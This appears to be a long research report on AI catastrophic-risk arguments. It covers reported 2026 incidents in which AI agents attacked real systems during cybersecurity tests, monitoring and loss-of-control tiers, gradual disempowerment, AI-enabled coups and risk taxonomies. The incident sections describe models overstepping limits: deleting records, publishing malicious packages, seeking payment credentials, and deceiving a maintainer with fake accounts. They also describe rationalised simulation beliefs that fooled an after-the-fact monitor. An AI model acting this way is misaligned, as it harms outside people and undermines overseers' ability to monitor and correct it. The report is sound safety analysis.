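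OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the agents that exchanged messages were a small minority. Most of these were stuck on tasks they couldn't solve. The study is also limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and could not question the model that did most of the damage.

### Recklessness in single agents

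Anthropic's four incidents were much smaller, and none involved agents working together. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added the fourth and published a far more detailed analysis. By then it had searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

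In each test, a model had to retrieve a piece of data from a machine in a fictional scenario. The outside firm that built the tests told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the instructions listed which systems the models were allowed to access. Four models were involved, in seven runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model then took user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the test with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so its fault was mostly that it hadn't checked.

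An unreleased research model did check whether the internet it could reach was real, and after a long examination it decided that it was a complete copy. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's replays it carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to give up on its task and finding no way to do so.

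The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public library from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Along the way, it had looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a phone number it needed. Nobody had given it a goal that involved money. It sought money because that would help with its task, as the power-seeking argument predicts.

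Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To find out whether that belief was causing its behaviour, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the outside world was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but they barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

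In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had said they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation and now thinks that Mythos 5 reasoned its way towards the conclusion that let it continue. It also thinks the models were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination with other agents.

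The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same model do something worse in a different kind of test, where the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* gives the institute's total as 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

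AISI (2026) reports that in the gravest case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to deceive the project's maintainer and pressure them into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". By contrast, Anthropic's own four incidents had involved no concealment.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. These results are hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from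 other companies.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic had the same problem when it simulated one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The improvement may be real, but a simulation can't show how either model would behave if it believed the victim existed.

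### Bad set-up or bad aims?

Some security experts think such incidents have little to do with rogue AI. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said that the model in the Hugging Face incident was doing what it was asked. On this reading, the companies should have expected a hack, because they gave hacking tasks to systems trained to be good at hacking and switched off the usual protections.

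In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to mount a cyberattack.

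But the records contradict the claim that the models did what they were asked. ExploitGym's public instructions name the target and the flaw that an agent must use, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. They disregarded the instructions because they thought doing so would help them pass. In the UK test, nobody had left the internet on by accident, and a fifth of Mythos 5's runs still ended in action against outsiders.

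Narrow training is a better explanation, but it explains how misalignment arises, so it isn't an alternative to misalignment. OpenAI found that one training run behind the main model had unintentionally rewarded it, increasingly, for searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools. The power-seeking argument requires only a machine that pursues a goal harder than its makers wanted and gains whatever access it needs along the way, not one with grand ambitions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", so the problem evidently extends beyond one test.

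The sceptics have a stronger case against the last steps of the argument. Nothing in these incidents suggests that people were about to lose control permanently. The agents got in one another's way and, as far as the investigators could tell, did not try to keep running after their tasks ended. To get from these incidents to a lasting takeover, one has to assume that systems become much more capable and that developers still haven't fixed the fault.

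The evidence on whether developers will fix biased reasoning in their models is mixed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, training on a wider set of such exercises lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The fault was therefore at least partly correctable, and Anthropic already had an early version of the remedy when it chose the more usable model.

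The evidence on monitoring is also mixed. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably catch behaviour like this. But a monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

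### Why the risk tiers are still exploratory

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier can reliably finish complicated tasks but falls short of an expert, and it deceives people only when a tester almost explicitly tells it to. A model in the middle tier is roughly as good as an expert at long projects and can reliably escape detection by a range of tests, including monitors that read its reasoning. A model in the top tier beats the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control.

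OpenAI says that these tiers, except for the parts on self-improvement, are exploratory and may change substantially. It doesn't give a reason, but incidents in the following months suggest several.

The top tier is almost impossible to observe, which is the most extreme form of the sandbagging problem. A model belongs there when evaluators can no longer tell whether it is evading their tests, so a harmless model and the most dangerous one could produce the same clean result.

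The tiers also describe what a model can do, but the incidents depended heavily on what it was inclined to do and where it was running. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured came from changing the instructions and software around a model, not its abilities. Under a tier based on ability alone, the model would get the same rating in both settings. Developers would also need to measure inclination, which they can't yet do well. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

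OpenAI's tiers apply to a model rather than to a group of agents working together. METR thinks the agents in July reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of them sacrificed their own chances of success to run experiments for the others. A developer that tested one copy at a time would have underestimated what 700 of them could do.

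Skill and stealth may also develop separately, although each tier of the framework groups them together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly skilled hackers, yet they stated their intentions in reasoning that OpenAI could read. They seem to be top-tier attackers who are rather poor at concealment, and the framework has no obvious place for that combination.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should write safety cases for their training runs. It conceded that these would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For example, nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents that would leave each other notes. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, know most of the ways a wing can fail before they build the next one.

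## How is the case for human disempowerment made?

Governments and companies need people's work, taxes, spending and consent, which gives people some influence over them. The case for human disempowerment is that AI could meet most of those needs instead, leaving people with little say over their future even if AI always followed orders. The argument draws mainly on history and economics, since no society has been through such a change. One of its most detailed critics accepts that most people could lose power this way, but expects a few owners and officials to keep theirs.

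### Four meanings of one word

The word "disempowerment" covers four outcomes, and evidence for one of them often tells us little about the others.

Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses "disempowerment" for what misaligned systems will do to humanity by 2100. In a reply to a reader, Dung explained that the word mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. Disempowerment in this sense is the same as the last step of the loss-of-control argument.

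*Gradual disempowerment* can happen without a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous, and perhaps still hold formal authority, but no longer influence civilisation's direction. This counts as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. The paper rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how it is divided among people, so a democracy and a world run by ten people could get the same score.

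That second world is called *power concentration*. A small group could gain power suddenly, by using AI to seize a state, or slowly, as everyone else stops mattering to the economy.

The fourth outcome happens to one person at a time. A person who lets a chatbot decide what is true, what is right or what to write to an ex-partner loses some independence of judgement but can still vote, work and own property.

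Making models obedient would reduce the risk of a takeover, in which the AI disobeys everyone, but could increase the risk of a coup, in which it does exactly what a few people tell it. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible whether or not the AI obeys, and much of the debate about it is over this claim.

### Why institutions serve people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the slow argument. It starts from two ways people influence large institutions: explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the institutions need them. A government that needs tax revenue, competent officials and a working army has reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

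David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, made the historical case in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. He argued that liberal democracy is recent because it was a competitive advantage only in the industrial age, when countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built richer economies and stronger armies.

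That claim is too strong as history. Slave owners needed slaves, and Stalin needed workers and soldiers. Being needed gives people something to bargain with, though they may not be able to use it. But the argument only requires that being needed has helped people, and that they would be in a weaker position without it.

In the next step of the argument, AI replaces human work and thinking across the economy, government and culture. Nobody has to plan this, because organisations that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume any sudden jump in what AI can do.

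People then lose the influence they had as a by-product, because institutions no longer depend on them. Their explicit influence formally remains but weakens. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely on AI advisers until they mostly pass on what the advisers recommend, which may well make them better at their jobs for a while. Voters who fear for their work will elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, but those candidates won't be able to slow automation without falling behind other countries. Duvenaud points out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

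AI can also make institutions better at things they already do against people's interests. A company that profits from keeping users on their phones would get better at keeping them there.

In the last step of the argument, the changes reinforce one another. Whoever has economic power can influence laws and the stories people tell about their society, and those stories affect what people buy, vote for and put up with. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans' loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had been killed.

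Writers disagree about where the spiral begins. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. The paper says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson is otherwise critical of the gradual argument but accepts a different point about culture, that ideas that are bad for people will face one less check if machines do the work. Until now, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or feeding themselves would not have lasted long.

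### A treasury that can do without wages

The government of an imaginary country collects $100 billion a year in taxes: $55 billion on wages, $25 billion on spending and $20 billion on profits. It pays out $30 billion in pensions and benefits. If a tenth of the population emigrated because they were unhappy, the treasury would lose about $8 billion in wage and spending taxes and save $3 billion in pensions and benefits, leaving it $5 billion worse off. The finance minister therefore has a reason to care whether people are content.

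Now suppose that AI takes over most paid work and the economy triples in size. The government collects $300 billion in taxes, of which $15 billion comes from wages, $45 billion from spending and $240 billion from the companies that run the machines. Since few people earn a wage, the government pays out $90 billion in benefits. If a tenth of the population left, it would lose $6 billion in taxes and save $9 billion in benefits, a net gain of $3 billion.

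The people in this country may live well, but a strike would no longer frighten the government, and a mutiny wouldn't either if drones had replaced most soldiers. The government would, however, listen to the companies that pay four-fifths of the taxes whenever they raised a concern.

Duvenaud thinks a government in this position would also restrict protest. Countries can tolerate roadblocks and demonstrations today because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of adults had no work, the state might not survive the disruption, and it would no longer need to let people move freely for the sake of the economy. Wiblin saw a tension, since people with unlimited free time and AI assistants ought to be more politically powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down for that reason.

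However, citizens can still vote even if the state no longer needs their taxes. A party that loses the support of a tenth of the electorate can lose office, even if those voters are a net cost to the treasury. To show that a state that doesn't need its citizens will ignore them, the argument needs a further cause, such as competition from less scrupulous countries, or officials gradually losing the ability to overrule the AI systems they depend on.

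Oil states are the closest thing to a real test of the case for disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that depends on AI for its revenue with *rentier states*, which earn most of their income from natural resources and so have less reason to look after their people. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. But both are monarchies in which ordinary people have little say in government. They are arguably better illustrations of disempowerment than a poor country would be, because they show that people can live comfortably and still have little political influence.

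Norway also has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most secure democracies. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still taxes wages heavily, so it isn't a clear counterexample. It does suggest that what a country has in place before the money arrives matters.

*Token Taxes* draws a similar lesson and urges governments to tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to share the proceeds. The tax would fall on tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The tax would help people who lose their wages, but it would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on them, which is the condition the paper warns about. Much would then depend on whether citizens had a right to the money that a later government couldn't easily take away.

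### Decline with and without a collapse

A separate argument is that small harms can add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh disagrees with the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive event.

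People already treat most of Kasirzadeh's disruptions as matters of ethics or social policy: manipulation by AI assistants, security breaches, mass surveillance and the resulting loss of trust, economic upheaval, and rights violations. None would be existential alone, but the worry is that they interact. A country whose citizens no longer trust the news, the banks or the government might not survive a shock, such as a large cyberattack, that it would have withstood twenty years earlier.

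Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles gradual disempowerment in its pace, and writers often cite the two together, but they end differently. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions weaken and then fail. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions may become extremely effective while serving people less and less, and nothing has to break down.

Accounts of how people would fare materially also differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the slow path as "gradual loss of control", and its flowchart ends with people who have lost their jobs and can't afford to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people could stay rich. Duvenaud expects prosperity first and then deprivation. For a long time, goods might get cheaper and everyone might have a luxury apartment while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes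 when that economy runs short of something basic, perhaps land or energy. A family on an acre would then be using resources that could run millions of digital minds, and others might come to see this as selfish.

That later stage is the most speculative part of the story. It requires many doublings of the economy, a scarcity that technology can't relieve, and a society that has come to value the digital minds more than the family. The loss of influence could happen without any of these.

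### Taking power without an army

A coup needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse to give it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, and let a very small group or a single person take over a state.

They describe three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of government or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one leader. An army of such machines would have no conscripts who might refuse to fire on a crowd. In the second, someone senior at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The model passes its security tests, and the armed forces deploy it. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty. In the third, a few officials or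 executives might have sole use of systems far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, and build up their power until nobody could stop them.

The three can work together. A company head with exclusive access to the best model is also well placed to build a hidden loyalty into it, and a president who wants loyal machines needs someone to supply them.

The argument is conceptual, since nobody has carried out a coup with AI in place of human helpers. Its historical premise, that coups need people's cooperation, is solid. The main uncertainty is how capable and reliable AI would have to be to replace those people. Relying on AI would also be risky for a plotter, because few people would be left to restrain the AI systems. If the systems were misaligned, the attempted coup could make an AI takeover easier.

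The remedies for a power grab are more specific than those for the slow form of disempowerment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to build models that refuse to help with a power grab, audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the strongest systems. They want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier, so that one compromised model can't control everything. An identifiable company or ministry could carry out each of these measures, but it is harder to identify who could prevent a decline that comes from everyone's ordinary business decisions.

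### What people hand over to Claude

The largest body of data concerns the fourth meaning of disempowerment, a single user's loss of judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their co-authors included Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who had both worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

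*Situational disempowerment*, the study's term, is the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to back a building project that would clear a forest, an AI assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, push them into a view of nature they don't really hold, or write a letter to the council that misstates their position.

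Researchers can rarely see a user's real values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a set of conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to believe that intelligence agencies were stalking them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

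Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked the AI to write every word of their messages to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes they ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In another 0.018%, users had apparently acted against their own values, and some regretted it immediately. One wrote of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

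Two further results come only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

Most of this is weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. The study's definition counts people as fully empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, even if they have no influence over their government. Sharma and colleagues themselves describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. They suggest a possible link between the two kinds of disempowerment, because people working with AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If those working with AI win because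 they are efficient, but their output reflects their values less faithfully, more and more important work will drift away from what people want. The study doesn't test this.

The thumbs-up result is more relevant because consumer choice is supposed to help keep companies serving people. If customers like being told what to think, at least in the moment, a company that gives them what they like won't correct the problem. But a click at the end of a chat is a hasty judgement, and people may later avoid what they approved of.

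### Could owners, voters or honest machines prevent it?

Davidson objects to the slow argument on the grounds that even if human wages disappeared, people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems would probably push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, money and the influence it buys would stay with humans, but only a small number of them. Davidson therefore regards the slow argument mainly as a useful way of looking at power concentration and misalignment.

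Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that ownership protects people only as far as the state enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn more if they are robbed of their savings, as a worker could. Defenders also think that formal ownership can stop giving the owner control. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it.

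The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks, because English monarchs lost their power in a way closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, works better. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats had the land and the political connections, and they could see the factories going up, yet most of the new wealth went to other people.

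Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that there was no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever. This mainly weakens the claim that people would end up destitute, since a population living on rents might be comfortable for centuries and still have no say in decisions.

Davidson also questions whether the people at the top would let it happen. A few dozen individuals run the leading states and AI companies. If engineers have learned to make AI trustworthy, these people could ask a truthful AI adviser with superhuman abilities whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but *all* humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

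One reply is that good warnings don't guarantee action, as climate change shows. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for leaving their affairs to machines afterwards. Each leader who took the deal would gain an advantage, which would pressure the others to take it too.

Another reply concerns whom an AI is aligned to. Organisations build and run most AI systems, and a system that works for a ministry will presumably serve the ministry. Its advice might be honest and still be of little use to a citizen who wants to weaken that ministry, because a law-abiding adviser could decline to help. Davidson's answer is that officials who saw their own systems working against them would change the systems' goals. That is convincing for a president, but much less so for an ordinary voter, who can't change the goals of a government's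 AI. Both sides expect most people to lose influence, but they disagree about whether anyone will keep it.

Davidson also describes a scenario, which he found more persuasive than expected, in which about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that is slightly misaligned but not seeking power. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down the long-term dangers. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, for example that an AI's own projects deserve a share of the world's resources. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The scenario requires the misalignment to stay mild for years, which Davidson doubts. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during that time, and they would either fix the fault or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be the ordinary problem of AI takeover.

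Davidson thinks work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people would have years to understand the problem, with better AI to help them, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no chance to react. Duvenaud disagrees, arguing that countries must improve their institutions for forecasting and coordination before people lose real power, because they will need those institutions to respond.

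### Resistance, and what would count as a test

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the slow scenarios leave out the resistance sociologists would expect. In the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies also have feedback loops that counteract this decline, as people organise, strike, pass laws and turn against technologies they once welcomed.

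Jedlička adds that people react to forecasts as well as events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before such AI exists. The conflict might do great damage of its own, so the argument isn't meant to be comforting, but it makes a smooth decline in human power look less likely than one with reversals and sudden breaks.

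The criticism applies more to the published scenarios than to Duvenaud, who expects mass protest and thinks governments will suppress it. It is unclear whether they could. A state with police machines that obey it might do so easily, and gradual disempowerment would then end in something very like the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because, by Duvenaud's account, its early stages should look like success, with cheaper goods, better services and politicians who seem to represent people more faithfully. Ten years of rising incomes would match both the theory's predictions and an optimist's. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%, but this figure doesn't help much because it isn't an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone. He considers the most likely course to be some gradual disempowerment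 followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover.

Duvenaud predicts that voters will keep electing politicians who promise human oversight of AI, and that those politicians, whatever their party, will remain unable to deliver it. This prediction could fail sooner. If a large country imposed a real limit on automation, kept it for a decade and stayed competitive, that would be good evidence against the mechanism.

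## Do the categories divide the risks cleanly?

Many scenarios fit two categories, and some fit none. For example, if people slowly lost their influence and a government then used obedient police machines to put down their protests, the result would be both gradual disempowerment and power concentration. The categories don't divide the risks cleanly because they sort by different things. "Misuse" is about what a person intends, "loss of control" is about whether people can still direct a machine, and "disempowerment" is about the outcome for everyone. "Biological" and "cyber" refer to fields, and "gradual" refers to speed.

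The categories overlap, as they would if a hospital sorted its patients into children, broken bones and ambulance arrivals. If a malicious person told an AI system to preserve itself, as the UK government imagined in 2023, and the system escaped control by hacking into other computers, that would be misuse, a cyberattack and loss of control at once.

### Why one taxonomy wasn't enough

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to organize the categories of AI risk. The MIT-led team found 65 documents that classify AI risks and copied 1,612 categories and subcategories from them into a database. They wanted to merge these into a single scheme but couldn't.

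Some of the documents classified risks by how they come about, with entries such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed particular hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind of list could serve as a set of subcategories for the other, because a careless engineer and a saboteur can both produce noisy data, and human error can lead to many other hazards.

The team therefore built two taxonomies to use together. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as "privacy and security" and "malicious actors and misuse", divided into 24 subdomains. With both, a user can find, for instance, every entry about cyberattacks in which an AI system makes the decision.

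Intent, which is supposed to separate misuse from accidents, left much of the database unsorted. Among the risks that the team could code, 34% were intentional, 35% were unintentional and 31% were neither. The last group includes risks that could be intentional or unintentional, as well as risks whose source documents didn't specify intent. The coders recorded only what each document stated, so part of the 31% reflects vague writing.

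The domains overlap too, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both "misinformation" and "malicious actors and misuse". A single reviewer put each risk in the domain that seemed most relevant, so the totals depend partly on that reviewer's judgement.

The totals also understate disempowerment, because the taxonomy has no heading for it and the nearest entries are split among three subdomains: loss of human agency (3% of risks), power centralisation (4%) and the devaluation of human effort (2%). Together these make up about 9% of the database, compared with 7% for AI systems pursuing their own goals and 5% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Some of the 9% will concern ordinary inequality or artists' incomes. All these figures measure how often people who list AI risks mention something, not how dangerous it is.

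According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. It still uses both taxonomies.

### Causes, adversaries and dimensions

Other researchers have tried to classify the risks by a single principle. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them by cause. *Malicious use* covers people who set out to do harm. *AI race* covers competition that pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. *Organisational risks* are accidents like Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion, in which a weak safety culture lets small faults grow into a disaster. *Rogue AIs* are systems that pursue flawed goals, or whose goals drift over time.

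This scheme gives competition its own heading, which the official lists don't. But one cause can lead to another, as when a race produces a weak safety culture, which can then produce a rogue AI. The scheme also spreads disempowerment even more widely than the MIT one does. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a regime that entrenches itself through surveillance. Under AI race, they discuss the automation of labour, and under rogue AIs, a scenario in which people gradually cede control to AI systems that misbehave only decades later.

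*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats races between developers as an "amplifier" that makes all three worse. That seems closer to how competition works, since a race between two companies does most of its harm through what they build or neglect. The practical drawback is that nobody may end up responsible for an amplifier, whereas an official responsible for a category has a budget and a deadline.

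In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind start by asking who, if anyone, is the adversary. In *misuse*, the user is the adversary and tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. *Mistakes* have no adversary, because the system doesn't know it is causing harm. *Structural risks* arise among many people, organisations or systems, and fixing any one of these would not have prevented the harm.

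The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for a system to "know" something, which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system "knows" if the reason for the harm lies in the system itself or in its training, so that researchers could in principle detect it there. A lending program that marks down minority applicants is therefore misaligned, although nobody would say it had thought about the matter. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has only made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. The definition gives researchers something to look for, but it also groups a biased loan program with a system that schemes against its makers.

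Google DeepMind's researchers chose these groups because each calls for different defences. Against a hostile user, a developer can restrict access to dangerous abilities and watch for attempts to reach them. Against a hostile model, it can limit the model's own permissions, as a company would with an employee it didn't trust. The researchers set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary testing to make severe ones unlikely. They also leave out structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

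A further proposal is to stop assigning each risk to one group and describe it along several dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven:

- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- whether people or AI systems act;
- whether one agent is involved or many;
- whether the causes form a straight chain or a tangle of feedback loops;
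- whether the harm stays with those directly involved or spills over to others;
- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

Some risks that usually have separate headings look very similar when described this way. CBRN weapons and cyberattacks match on six of the seven dimensions. They differ only in who acts, since a person has to release a pathogen but an AI system could run a cyberattack alone. A sudden loss of control differs from a cyberattack only in intent and who acts. A slow loss of control differs most from the others, because it involves many agents, feedback loops and no intent. This may help explain why companies mostly test for the first three, since their tests suit a single capable model and a short chain of events.

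The descriptions still require judgement, and some are hard to accept. The paper says that the harm from CBRN weapons stays mostly with those directly involved, though an epidemic would mainly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. Its text and summary table also give different descriptions of gradual loss of control on two of the seven dimensions. Using seven questions instead of one allows more disagreements of this kind, but it also lets readers see which answer they dispute.

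### Five cases in one grid

The table compares the schemes on five cases: a novice uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, a state hacker directs an AI agent, an agent attacks an organisation that nobody told it to attack, officials use AI to seize power, and companies and ministries stop needing workers. The classifications in the last three columns are this report's own, based on each scheme's definitions.

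| Case | Who intends the harm? | Who acts? | Event or slow process? | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and pathogen | The novice | The novice, with AI advice | Event | Malicious use | Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| State hacker and agent | The hacker and the state | Mostly the agent | Event | AI race or malicious use | Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
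| Agent attacking unasked | No person | The agent | Event | Rogue AIs or organisational risks | Misalignment or mistake | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Officials seizing power | The officials | Officials and AI systems | Either | Malicious use | Misuse or none | Power centralisation, or surveillance and influence |
| Institutions without workers | Nobody | Many organisations | Slow process | AI race | Structural risk | Devaluation of human effort, or loss of human agency |

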